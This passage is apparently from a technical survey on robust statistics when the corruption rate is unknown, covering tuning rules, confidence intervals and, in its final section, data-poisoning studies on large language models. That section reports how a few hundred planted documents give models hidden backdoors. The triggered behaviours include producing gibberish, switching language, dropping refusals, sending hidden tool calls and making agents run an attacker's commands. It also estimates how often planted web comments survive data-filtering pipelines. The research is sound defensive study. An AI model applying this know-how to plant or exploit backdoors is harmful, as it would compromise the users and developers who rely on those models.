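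The selected rate is not an estimate of ε. In the example, the method selects 0.05, but ε could be 0.15. Only the ranges for 0.4 and 0.2 would then be reliable, so the true value could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.55, and the returned value of 0.08 could be off by as much as 0.47. The method is nearly as accurate as the actual ε allows, but the analyst doesn't learn how accurate that is.

### When the variance is also unknown

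The grid method can fail when a second quantity is unknown. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the mean of the clean data, which can have any distribution with a finite standard deviation σ. If ε is known, the analyst can trim a share ε of the records from each end. If σ is known, the analyst can instead keep removing the record farthest from the mean until the spread falls to about σ. Both methods have an error of order σ√ε, which is the best possible.

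Jain and colleagues prove that no method achieves this when both are unknown. Consider a file in which 90 percent of the records are 0 and 10 percent are 21. There are two explanations:

- All the records are clean. Then ε is zero and the clean mean is 2.1.
- Clean records are always 0, and 10 percent of the file is corrupt. Then σ is zero and the clean mean is 0.

Under both explanations σ√ε is zero, so the error should be zero too. Even if the analyst allows an additional error of 1, no single answer lies within 1 of both 2.1 and 0. For any larger allowance, replacing 21 with a large enough number creates the same problem.

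The proof for the grid method relies on ordering the assumed corruption rates, so that the right one can be compared with every more cautious one. When the variance is also unknown, there may be no such order. Here one explanation has a lower corruption rate but a higher variance than the other, so neither is more cautious.

The counterexample works only if the clean data can have any shape. If the clean data are normal and ε is at most 20 percent, the median absolute deviation estimates σ to within a factor of about 1.4. The analyst can increase f to allow for that factor and then use the grid method as before.

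### When the smoothness is also unknown

A similar problem arises in estimating a probability density at one point without assuming a family such as the normal. The usual estimator takes the share of records in a window around the point and divides it by the window's width h. Liu and Gao (2018), in *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data*, analyse its error under Huber's model. Ignoring constants, the error has three parts:

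- h^s, because the density varies within the window. Here s measures how smooth the density is, and a larger s means a smoother one.
- 1/√(nh), from sampling noise.
- ε/h, because all the bad records may fall inside the window.

A wide window reduces the last two parts but increases the first. If the analyst knows ε but not s, Lepski's method selects the widest window whose estimate agrees with those from all narrower ones. If the analyst knows s but not ε, a reversed version of the method selects the narrowest window whose estimate agrees with those from all wider ones. In either case, the loss of accuracy is small, about the same as from having n/log n records instead of n.

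If both the corruption rate and the smoothness of the clean density are unknown, the loss of accuracy can be severe. Suppose 1 percent of the records form a narrow spike at the point of interest. The clean density may be rough and include the spike, or it may be smooth and the spike may be corruption. Liu and Gao prove that no estimator's error can shrink like a power of 1/n plus a power of ε, with powers that depend only on the smoothness of the actual density.

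For example, if the density has smoothness 1 and ε is 0.01, an analyst who knows the smoothness can reach an error of about 0.1 with unlimited data, ignoring constants. If the estimator must also converge on clean densities of smoothness 0.5, its worst-case error is at least about 0.22, and if it must converge on clean densities of smoothness 0.1, at least about 0.66.

If the analyst knows a minimum smoothness, an estimator can still converge to the truth as n grows and ε shrinks. If the corrupting distribution Q has a smooth density, narrow spikes of corruption can't occur, so the error has a corruption term of order ε even when ε and both smoothness levels are unknown.

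Even with a smooth Q, not knowing ε can reduce accuracy. If almost no bad records fall near the point, the density of the file there is 1−ε times the clean density. When ε is 5 percent, the estimate is 5 percent too low unless the analyst knows ε and divides by 0.95.

### Tests that depend sharply on the rate

A wrong corruption rate can do more harm when deciding which of two known distributions produced the data than in estimation. Vallinayagam and colleagues show this with the three-outcome example from the comparison of corruption models. Distribution p can, for example, give outcomes A, B and C probabilities of about 0.490, 0.508 and 0.002, while q gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

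At a corruption rate of 0.2 percent, a Huber adversary can make C equally common in both cases, so the test has to rely on the small differences in A and B. If the rate is slightly lower, C remains a little more common under p and still provides some evidence.

The table applies the paper's formulas to Huber contamination. In each row, the probabilities are rescaled so that corruption at the stated rate is just enough to hide C. The sample sizes leave out a constant factor.

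| Corruption rate | Records needed | At a rate 5% lower | At half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 152 | 149 | 106 |
| 0.2% | 15,600 | 15,100 | 4,100 |
| 0.02% | 1.56 million | 1.29 million | 56,000 |
| 0.00004% | 390 billion | 3.9 billion | 29 million |

An analyst who knows only an upper bound on the corruption rate has to choose a sample size large enough for that bound. If the bound is 0.02 percent and the true rate is half that, the analyst collects about 28 times as many records as necessary. The required sample size changes more abruptly as the rate falls, and in the last row a 5 percent change in the rate changes it a hundredfold. At a rate of 2 percent, however, doubling the assumed rate increases the required sample size by less than half.

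These jumps are also limited in size. If the total variation (TV) distance T between the two distributions is at least four times the corruption rate ε, the sample size is between order 1/T and order 1/T². Changing ε by order ε² or less changes the sample size by at most a constant factor.

If the assumed corruption rate is too low, the test can choose the wrong distribution almost every time. Suppose the data come from q with a true corruption rate of 0.2 percent, and the analyst designs the test for 0.1 percent. At 0.1 percent, an adversary could make C at most half as common under q as under p, so the test counts each C as two-to-one evidence for p. At the true rate, the data contain enough Cs to outweigh the evidence for q from A and B. With 100,000 records, the test wrongly chooses p about 98 percent of the time, and the error rate rises with more data. A test designed for 0.2 percent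 makes this mistake about 0.6 percent of the time.

In this example, underestimating the corruption rate by half causes failure when the true rate is below about 0.5 percent, but not when it is 2 percent. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small relative underestimate can cause failure if the true rate is low enough. Their result applies to worst-case corruption and a pair of distributions built for the purpose, so most tests will be less fragile, but it rules out a general guarantee that a nearly correct rate is good enough.

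### The elbow rule

In the optimistically weighted likelihood (OWL), β limits how much weight can move between records. Dewaskar and colleagues suggest choosing β from the data. They run OWL at many values of β and record the KL divergence between the reweighted data and the fitted model. With unlimited data, this divergence falls as β rises, reaches zero when β equals the misfit (the smallest TV distance between the data and any member of the model family), and stays there. The curve therefore has a bend, or elbow, at the misfit. In practice, they smooth the curve and pick a point where it bends most sharply.

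The misfit is at most ε, because the true distribution belongs to the family and lies within ε of the data. The misfit may be much smaller. If 5 percent of the records are at exactly 10 and the model is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the misfit is 0.05 and the elbow appears at the true rate. If an instrument instead reads one standard deviation too high on 5 percent of the records, a normal distribution centred at 0.038 is within about 0.010 of the data, so the elbow appears at about a fifth of the true rate.

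Such a low value does no harm in OWL. When β equals the misfit, OWL becomes minimum-TV fitting, which doesn't require a corruption rate and still comes within a TV distance of 2ε of the clean distribution. But an analyst who used 0.010 as the trimming share in another method, or as the rate in an error bound, would be using a fifth of the true rate.

In simulations by Dewaskar and colleagues, OWL performed almost identically with the elbow rule and with the true ε. These tests favoured the rule because most of the corrupted records were easy to spot. In the linear regression simulations, for example, corrupted responses were set to three times the largest response in the training data. Such corruption makes the misfit nearly equal to ε.

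They also applied the rule to a 16,560-household study of small loans in Mexico, where removing a handful of households could change the ordinary least-squares result. Among 50 values of β between 0.0001 and 0.1, the elbow appeared at 0.005. OWL then reduced the weight of about 1 percent of households, those with extreme profits, and estimated that access to loans raised profits by 0.6 dollars per fortnight (adjusted for purchasing power). The estimate changed rapidly with β below 0.005 and was quite stable above it.

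Plotting the estimate against β in this way is useful with any method that takes a corruption rate as input. If the estimate is stable over a range of β, the choice of β within that range hardly matters. The estimate can still be wrong, because inconspicuous corruption can shift it by a similar amount at every β.

### Validation on corrupted data

Analysts usually choose tuning parameters by testing each candidate on held-out records. This can fail for β because the held-out records contain the same corruption. If 5 percent of the records are at 10, the true centre of 0 has a mean squared error of 5.95 on held-out data, while the ordinary mean of 0.5 has an error of 5.70. Validation in this case therefore leads analysts to choose β = 0, which gives no protection against corruption.

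A robust score is better, but dropping the largest held-out errors before averaging again requires the analyst to know what share to drop. The median held-out error needs no rate and would favour 0 here. However, it ignores the worst half of the predictions, so a model could fail on a large minority of cases without affecting its score.

Random label flips are an exception. At a flip rate of ρ,

measured accuracy = ρ + (1−2ρ) × true accuracy

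When ρ is below one half, the most accurate classifier also has the highest expected score on the noisy labels, but the gaps between classifiers shrink. At ρ = 0.2, a gap of 2 points becomes 1.2 points, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many records.

Concentrated errors can reverse the ranking, as in the earlier example where the damaged classifier matched more held-out labels than the correct one. Auditing a random sample of 500 records would reveal the better classifier in that case. After the auditors remove the corrupted records, about 475 remain, and the damaged classifier would be wrong on about 19 of them and the correct one on none. If analysts can audit that many records, using them as validation data may help more than using them only to estimate ε.

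### Simulations with a wrong assumed rate

*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) compared a range of mean estimators, mostly on normal data with 500 records and 500 dimensions. As the assumed corruption rate β rose from zero to 45 percent on clean data, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and another method that removes a fixed share of records became much less accurate, because β directly sets how much data they discard. On corrupted data, the accuracy of the best methods did not depend strongly on β as long as it was at least the true rate.

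The choice of stopping rule had a much larger effect. The original spectral filter stopped only once the highest variance in any direction fell to 1 + 3β·log(1/β) or below. This threshold is 1.69 at β = 0.1 and never exceeds 2.11. When there are as many dimensions as records, the highest variance of clean data is about 4 by chance alone, so the filter keeps deleting good records.

Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with one that depends on the number of records and dimensions but not on β. These are the average errors at a corruption rate of 10 percent, with β set to the true rate:

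| Method | 500 records | 200 records |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Spectral filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Spectral filter, new threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |

The mean of the clean records alone would have an error of about 1.05 with 500 records and 1.67 with 200, so the corrected filter removed nearly all the effect of the corruption. The original filter did far worse than the ordinary mean even though it was given the correct rate. When a robust method gives strange results, an analyst should therefore check its assumptions about sample size as well as the assumed rate.

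For methods that reweight records instead of deleting them, theory shows roughly how much a cautious guess at the corruption rate increases the error bound. Zhang and Singer (2026), in *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting*, fit models by matching averages such as the mean and covariance, reweighting each record's gradient during the fit. No record may get more than 1/(1−β) times its equal share of the weight, where β is the assumed corruption rate. The corruption term in their error bound is proportional to √(β/(1−2β)), which is 0.24 at β = 0.05, 0.35 at 0.10 and 0.58 at 0.20. Assuming 20 percent when the true rate is 5 percent makes this term about 2.4 times as large. The guarantee also requires β to be below one third, which limits how high the guess can be.

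## Stating uncertainty when the corruption rate is unknown

A rate-free estimate can be accurate and still lack a usable error bar, because its error depends on the unknown corruption rate ε.

For the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the bound on the median's error from Luo and Gao gives the 95 percent interval

median ± 2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε)

To use it, the analyst has to enter ε.

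An analyst who knows only an upper bound ε_max on the corruption rate can use it in place of the rate. The interval is then also valid at every lower rate, because the contaminating distribution Q may produce clean records. But with a bound of 5 percent, the interval never gets narrower than ±0.13, no matter how many records there are or how clean they are.

### The best possible length

Luo and Gao asked whether a valid interval can be shorter when the data happen to be clean. They considered intervals that contain the true centre with the required probability for every Q and every ε up to 5 percent. The best possible length is of order

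1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε)

On clean data only the first term remains. The second term shrinks just as slowly, so reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.00000001 only halves it. The interval is this wide even for a perfectly clean file, because it must also be valid for corrupted files that look the same.

To see what such a file looks like, suppose the data are clean draws from N(0, 1), but a sceptic suggests that the true centre is δ and that 5 percent of the records are corrupt. The corruption would then need the density

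q(x) = (φ(x) − 0.95φ(x−δ)) / 0.05

where φ is the standard normal density. The ratio φ(x−δ)/φ(x) equals exp(δx − δ²/2), which grows with x. So q is positive only up to the point

x = 0.051/δ + δ/2

Beyond this point, the sceptic's clean component alone would put more records in the tail than the file has, and only records this far out can refute the sceptic. The largest of n normal records is about √(2 log n), or roughly 4.3 for 10,000 records. If 0.051/δ is larger than that, the file has almost no records where the two explanations differ.

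In their proof, Luo and Gao cut off the tail of N(δ, 1) at a distance of order √log n. This puts the sceptic's mixture within TV distance α/n of N(0, 1), where α is the allowed error probability. Over n records the difference adds up to at most α, which is too small for a test to tell the two distributions apart reliably. Halving δ requires looking twice as far into the tail, which multiplies log n by four and so raises the number of records needed from n to n⁴.

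### Building the interval from the tails

Corruption at a rate of at most 5 percent can add any kind of record to a tail but can reduce the tail's clean probability by at most 5 percent. This gives a simple way to bound the centre.

In a file of 10,000 clean records with a true centre of 0, the 90th percentile is about 1.28. With 97.5 percent confidence, the distribution behind the file puts at most 10.6 percent of its probability above that value. The clean distribution therefore puts at most 10.6/0.95 = 11.1 percent there, so its centre is at most 0.063. The same calculation gives a lower limit of −0.063 at the 10th percentile and limits of ±0.092 at the median.

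If 5 percent of the records lie far out on the right instead, the 90th percentile rises to 1.62 and the upper limit to 0.40, while the median gives an upper limit of 0.16. Since no percentile is best for every kind of corruption, Luo and Gao combine many of them:

1. Consider every t from 1.6 up to Φ⁻¹(1 − √(log(2/α)/(2n))). For a 95 percent interval, α is 0.05.
2. For each t, find the value that a share 2(1 − Φ(t)) of the records fall below. Add t and subtract 2/t to get a lower limit.
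3. Find the value that the same share of records fall above. Subtract t and add 2/t to get an upper limit.
4. Report the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

With probability at least 95 percent, all these limits hold simultaneously for any Q and any corruption rate up to 5 percent. Large values of t use the most extreme records and give tight limits when corruption is rare, while smaller values give better limits when it is more common. The interval therefore adapts to ε, even though ε is not used to compute it.

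For 10,000 clean records, the highest t is 2.21. These are the typical lower limits when the true centre is 0:

| t | Share of records below the percentile | Percentile | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 11.0% | −1.229 | −0.88 |
| 1.90 | 5.7% | −1.577 | −0.73 |
| 2.21 | 2.7% | −1.925 | −0.62 |

The upper limits mirror these, so the interval is about ±0.62. The median interval with ε set at the ceiling is ±0.16, and the classical interval for data known to be clean is ±0.02. By these formulas, Luo and Gao's interval becomes shorter than the ceiling interval only at around 10⁴⁸ records, so its advantage is purely asymptotic.

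Most of the width comes from the allowance of 2/t, which is set large so that one formula can cover every t. On the same data, using the 10th and 90th percentiles gave a valid interval a tenth as long. With a million clean records, the 1st and 99th percentiles give about ±0.027, compared with ±0.002 for the classical interval. At realistic sample sizes, then, not knowing ε widens the interval by far less than the published interval suggests.

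### Lowering the ceiling

Luo and Gao also give the best length for any ceiling up to 5 percent. It is of order

1/√n + ε_max/√log(nε_max² + e) + ε_max/√log(ε_max/ε + e)

On clean data with a ceiling of 5 percent, this length is 0.037 for 10,000 records and 0.019 for a million, ignoring constants. Using the ceiling as ε in the known-rate formula 1/√n + ε gives 0.060 and 0.051. The n⁴ rule applies only to very large samples, since here a hundredfold increase in records roughly halves the length.

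If the upper bound on the corruption rate ε is no higher than about 1/√n, which is 1 percent for 10,000 records, not knowing ε widens the confidence interval by at most a constant factor. An audit that lowers the bound from 5 to 1 percent narrows the interval for the median from ±0.16 to ±0.06 without any new records.

A version with larger constants works for higher ceilings, up to 49 percent. With a ceiling of 99 percent, Luo and Gao replace the interval with a union of several intervals around the candidates from list-decodable learning.

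### Many dimensions

In October 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues extended the theorem to normal data in d dimensions with variance 1 in every direction. A confidence region takes the place of the interval, and its diameter is the largest distance between two of its points. With a ceiling of 5 percent, the best diameter at a fixed confidence level is of order

1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε)

If the corruption rate ε is known, the diameter of the confidence set is of order √(d/n) + ε. To reach the best diameter without knowing ε, one can compute one-dimensional confidence limits in every direction and keep the points that satisfy all of them. Checking all directions takes time exponential in d.

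Diakonikolas and colleagues also give evidence, again from statistical query algorithms, that no fast algorithm can match this diameter. Here each query is a function with values between −1 and 1, and the algorithm receives the function's average to within a tolerance τ. Answering one such query from real data takes about 1/τ² records. They prove that such an algorithm with a diameter of order 1/√m needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or a tolerance so small that answering a query would take at least d^(cm) records, for some constant c.

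In the proof, an adversary hides a shifted mean by choosing Q so that the first m moments of the corrupted data (averages of products of up to m coordinates) equal those of clean data with a different centre. An algorithm in the class then has to examine higher moments, whose number grows roughly like d^m. As with earlier bounds of this type, algorithms outside the class might do better.

Their own algorithm nearly matches the barrier:

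1. Compute a robust estimate of the centre from a separate part of the data.
2. For each assumed rate on a doubling grid, look for weights on the remaining records that make their low-order moments match those of a normal distribution around that estimate. At an assumed rate of β, no record may get more than 1/(1−β) times its equal share. Lower rates require more moments to match.
3. Take the smallest rate for which such weights exist.
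4. Report a ball around the estimate, with a radius of 11 divided by the square root of the number of moments matched at that rate.

Step 2 is a linear program. The method uses d^m records and time of order d^(O(m)), and its diameter exceeds the best possible order by a term of order 1/√m. The published constants make it impractical. In 100 dimensions, the algorithm doesn't match any moments until m is at least 8, which takes 10¹⁶ records. The radius is then at least 7.8 standard deviations.

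In high dimensions, not knowing ε makes the error bar both wide and hard to compute, although fast algorithms can still estimate the centre accurately.

### How the price varies

In every row of the next table, an analyst who knew that the data were free of corruption could achieve a confidence interval with length of order 1/√n. For the last row, the analyst would instead need to know that values go missing at random. The middle column gives the shortest possible length on the same data when the analyst knows only a constant upper bound on the corruption rate.

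| Problem | Best length | Records needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal centre, standard deviation known | 1/√log n | n⁴ |
| Normal centre, standard deviation unknown | constant | impossible |
| Normal centre, TV corruption | constant | impossible |
| Centre of a Laplace distribution | constant | impossible |
| Centre of an average of four uniform variables | 1/n^(1/4) | 16n |
| Normal centre, bad records with the same normal noise | 1/n^(1/4) | 16n |
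| Regression slope, corruption in the noise only | 1/√n | 4n |
| Share of positive labels, not near 0 or 1 | constant | impossible |
| Normal mean, some values missing at random | 1/√log n | n⁴ |

The minimum interval length depends largely on the tails of the clean distribution. For a Laplace distribution, which is heavier-tailed than a normal, shifting the density by δ never raises it by more than a factor of exp(δ). With a 5 percent ceiling on the corruption rate, q therefore stays positive everywhere for any δ up to 0.051, and no interval can be shorter than 0.051 even with infinitely many clean records. An average of four uniform variables has a bounded range, so even a small shift puts probability on values where the file has no records, which reveals the shift. Under TV corruption, the adversary can delete the tail records that would reveal the shift. N(0, 1) is within TV distance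 0.05 of N(0.125, 1), so the interval must be at least 0.125 long.

An unknown standard deviation is a more common obstacle. Clean N(0, 1) data have the same distribution as a mixture of 95 percent N(0.04, 0.99²) and 5 percent corruption. The narrower normal distribution has lighter tails, so there is no shortfall in the tail. Luo and Gao prove that neither knowing the standard deviation to within a factor of two nor plugging in an estimate helps. Analysts rarely know the exact standard deviation, so an interval based on the ceiling usually has the best achievable order. If ε is known to within a factor of two, the median interval with an estimated standard deviation keeps its usual order.

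Not knowing the corruption rate adds less uncertainty when the corruption distribution Q is restricted. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for Efron's two-groups model, in which each bad record has its own centre but the same normal noise as the clean ones. The noise smooths the corruption, so the corruption can't exactly fill the gap between two clean densities.

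### Regression without a price

In linear regression, not knowing the corruption rate ε does not increase the order of the length of a slope's confidence interval if corruption affects only the noise and is independent of the inputs. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* gives an interval with length of order 1/(√n(1−ε)), which is the best possible order even when ε is known.

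Suppose there is one normally distributed input x, with true slope b. Dividing the response by x gives b plus noise/x. Since x is equally likely to be positive or negative and is independent of the noise, these ratios are symmetric around b, whatever the corruption looks like. Their median is therefore unbiased at any corruption rate ε. For 10,000 records, the interval from the 48.6th to the 51.4th percentile of the ratios contains b with at least 95 percent probability. Corruption leaves fewer ratios close to b, so the interval widens automatically when the data are worse.

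When there are several inputs, the method first removes the effect of all but the one being studied. For each candidate slope, it then clips the residuals with a smooth bounded function and keeps the slope if the clipped residuals show no clear association with that input. The proof requires the number of records to be much larger than the square of the number of inputs.

In simulations with 20 inputs and 200 or 1,000 records, the method's coverage stayed above 95 percent at corruption rates up to 80 percent. Several competing methods gave very long intervals when the data contained gross outliers. Bootstrapping the residuals of a Huber regression, which means repeatedly refitting to resampled residuals, worked surprisingly well, but its coverage tended to be below 95 percent and it took 25 to 180 times as long.

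On Boston housing data, least squares found 8 of 11 inputs significant at the 5 percent level, and the robust method found 6. After the researchers added large errors to about 10 percent of the responses, the robust method still found 4.

The assumption that errors are independent of the input is essential. Without it, clean data with a slope of 0 can look exactly like data with a slope of 0.07 and 40 percent corruption. If the inputs may also be corrupt, corrupting a third of the records is enough to make a slope of 0.01 look like 0. An interval that allows for such corruption has to include both slopes being compared, at any sample size.

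### Labels, counts and missing values

*Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives an example of how wide the interval must be for yes-or-no data. If 10 percent of the values are ones, an interval that allows for 10 percent corruption must include both 0 and 0.1 at any sample size.

Intervals can be shorter when the share is near 0 or 1, because corruption can add positives but can't hide most of the genuine ones. If 10,000 records contain no positives and ε is below one half, the interval from 0 to 0.0015 is valid at the 95 percent level. In general, the best interval length for yes-or-no data is of the order of the sum of 1/n, ε, and the smaller of the share and one minus the share.

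When each record counts the successes in m trials, the distribution of the counts gets closer to normal as m grows, and the interval behaves like the one for a normal centre. Cho and colleagues also study a random network in which an adversary controls the links of some nodes. The link probability is as easy to estimate as in the corresponding binomial problem, but no valid interval shrinks as ε approaches zero, because such an interval could be used to detect hidden communities in networks where earlier work proved detection impossible.

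With missing data, the analyst sees how many values are missing but not why. Ma and colleagues assume that every recorded value is genuine. Some values go missing at random, and others may go missing for reasons related to their size. If nothing is missing, the interval for a normal mean has the usual length of order 1/√n. If a constant share goes missing at random but the analyst can't be sure of the cause, the length rises to order 1/√log n. If the cause does depend on the values, the length is of that order even for an analyst who knows the shares of each kind, so not knowing them doesn't change the order. These results assume a known standard deviation. If the analyst knows neither the standard deviation nor the shares, the interval stops shrinking as n grows.

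### What to report

An analyst who cannot defend a single value of ε can report the result for several. Suppose the median of 10,000 records is 0.20 and the clean standard deviation is 1. The percentile argument used above gives the half-width

Φ⁻¹((0.5 + 0.98/√n)/(1−ε))

The next table compares it with Luo and Gao's formula.

| Assumed ε | Luo and Gao's formula | Percentile calculation |
|---|---|---|
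| 0 | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| 10% | −0.09 to 0.49 | 0.03 to 0.37 |

Luo and Gao's formula uses rounder constants, so it gives wider intervals. All the rows in the last column rely on the same statement about where the median of the file lies, so one 95 percent guarantee covers the whole column. Readers can choose the row that matches their view of the data.

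An analyst with room for only one sentence can report the largest ε at which the conclusion holds. Here the centre is above zero unless more than 12 percent of the records are corrupt, or 6 percent by the looser formula. Readers can compare this threshold with outside evidence, such as the earlier audit of 500 records, which gave an upper limit of 4.9 percent on the corruption rate, well below 12. The audit's limit can also be wrong, so the two 95 percent statements together guarantee only 90 percent confidence.

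The same approach works for a classifier's test score. Suppose a classifier agrees with 92 percent of the labels in a large test file, and a share ε of the file is corrupt. Its accuracy on clean data is then at least

(0.92 − ε)/(1−ε)

This stays above 90 percent for any ε up to 20 percent. A comparison between two classifiers is much more sensitive to ε. If one scores 2 percentage points higher than the other on the same file, corrupt records could account for the whole difference once ε reaches 2 percent.

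## Corrupted data in the training of large neural networks

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that comes mostly from the web, where anyone who can publish a page can add to the contamination distribution Q. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of examples how to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both stages usually minimise cross-entropy, so they fit the model by maximum likelihood to data that nobody can read in full.

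The theorems about normal distributions and linear models don't cover large neural networks, but experiments can check whether the same patterns appear. Studies of pretraining used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 percent, which would be 260 million tokens in a corpus of 260 billion. Newer experiments suggest that a far smaller share can be enough for an attack to succeed, because the number of planted documents matters more than their share.

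### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At the standard setting, they used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, giving 72 models.

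Models trained on the planted documents learned a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. In this case, they wrote gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output on 300 test passages. At a rise of 50, the text was already visibly worse.

The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 planted documents and worked at every size with 250. The last column of the table gives approximate values from a chart published by Anthropic, which took part in the study.

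| Parameters | Training tokens | Planted share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model showed the weakest effect, the opposite of what we would expect if the share of planted text decided the outcome. With 500 planted documents, the curves for all four model sizes were nearly identical throughout training.

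In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of planted data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. The model needed somewhat more examples when they were packed densely into the same training steps, perhaps because learning the behavior takes a certain number of successive updates. The amount of earlier clean training made no clear difference. Four batches of planted data were enough whether the model had already seen 35,000 clean batches or 142,000.

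Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For k planted examples in a dataset of n, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

By this formula, a 50 percent success rate takes about 17 planted examples when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 100,000. Other formulas might fit equally well, so the curve only summarizes these runs. In experiments that fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 planted examples gave a success rate above 80 percent at dataset sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

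The required number depends on how the model is trained. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate (the size of each update) by a factor of 16.

### Why such a small share is enough

The local corruption rate explains much of this. Suppose a phrase occurs once in a billion clean samples but once in a million samples overall. Then 99.9 percent of the samples that contain it are corrupted. A flexible model learns what follows the phrase almost entirely from planted text, while its average error over ordinary text barely changes.

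The argument behind the error floor leads to the same conclusion. Two clean distributions that differ only in what follows this phrase are within one in a billion of each other in TV distance. A corruption rate of about one in a billion can therefore make it impossible to tell which one is true, even if they require completely different behavior after the phrase.

The local rate can't be the whole explanation, because it was also close to 1 in the runs with 100 documents, which failed. A network must also train on enough planted examples to learn the behavior. Adding clean text doesn't change the number of planted examples, and it lowers the local rate only if the added text contains the trigger.

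If the trigger is a common phrase, the share of planted text should matter again. In a corpus of a billion clean documents and 250 planted ones, if one clean document in a billion contains the trigger, 99.6 percent of the documents with the trigger are planted. If one in 10,000 contains it, there are 100,000 clean examples, and the planted share falls to 0.25 percent. Souly and colleagues used unusual triggers, so their results don't show that 250 documents could change how a model responds to everyday language.

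These results contradict the assumption that an attacker needs the same ε for every corpus, but they are compatible with Huber's model, which allows any value of ε. Asymptotic theory usually holds ε fixed as n grows, so the number of corrupted records grows too, whereas in these experiments that number stays fixed and ε shrinks like 1/n. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), for example, analyses backdoors with the planted fraction as a fixed parameter. In its squared-loss model, a larger fraction strengthens the effect of a weak trigger but can reduce that of a strong one. Such a theory can describe a dataset with a given mixture, but it doesn't predict how many documents an attacker needs as the corpus grows.

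### Replications and the effect of model size

Later experiments support the importance of the number of planted examples, but not a universal threshold of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made the model send hidden calls to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples reached a 90 percent success rate, even when planted examples made up 49 percent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 planted examples, and near the threshold it depended on the random seed. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181, so these runs test dilution over a much narrower range than those of Souly and colleagues.

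Larger models may need fewer planted examples to acquire a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports this pattern in a comparison of models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, both fine-tuned by training only a small set of added weights. However, the results for the smaller model come from a single seed.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied model size more broadly in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. Between 0 and 2 percent of each set (at most 100 examples) was harmful. After five passes through the data, they scored each model from 0 to 1 on how much harmful behavior it had learned, and regressed this score on the logarithm of the number of parameters.

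| Harmful examples | Coefficient on log size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to dangerous requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Politically slanted news | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code that is insecure only in a certain year | 0.024 | 0.129 |

A positive coefficient means larger models learned more of the harmful behavior. The evidence is weakest for the insecure code dataset, which is the only backdoor of the three. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, and without it the coefficient is statistically significant for all three datasets. The lowest nonzero corruption rate was 0.5 percent, far above what an attacker could expect to reach in pretraining. Since every dataset had the same size, the study can't separate the effect of the number of harmful examples from the effect of their share.

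Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor planted in pretraining data worked much more often in larger models. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were planted, and then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command, and the researchers counted a success if at least one of 32 attempts at a test prompt produced that command. From the smallest model to the largest, the success rates were 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 percent with a trigger that looked like an ordinary file path, and 2.1, 4.0 and 10.5 percent with an unusual string of symbols.

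Hu and colleagues found that the largest model's success rate was still above zero when planted data made up 0.0005 percent of the corpus. That share is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. However, Hu and colleagues ran each of the lower rates only once. They also kept the corpus size fixed, so they didn't test dilution.

None of these models is as large as today's leading systems. Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviors.

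### From a web page to a training set

An attacker also has to get text past the filters that developers apply to web data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many training sets draw on. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted comments into saved copies of pages and ran the copies through an open data pipeline.

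| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes general quality rules | 28.8% |
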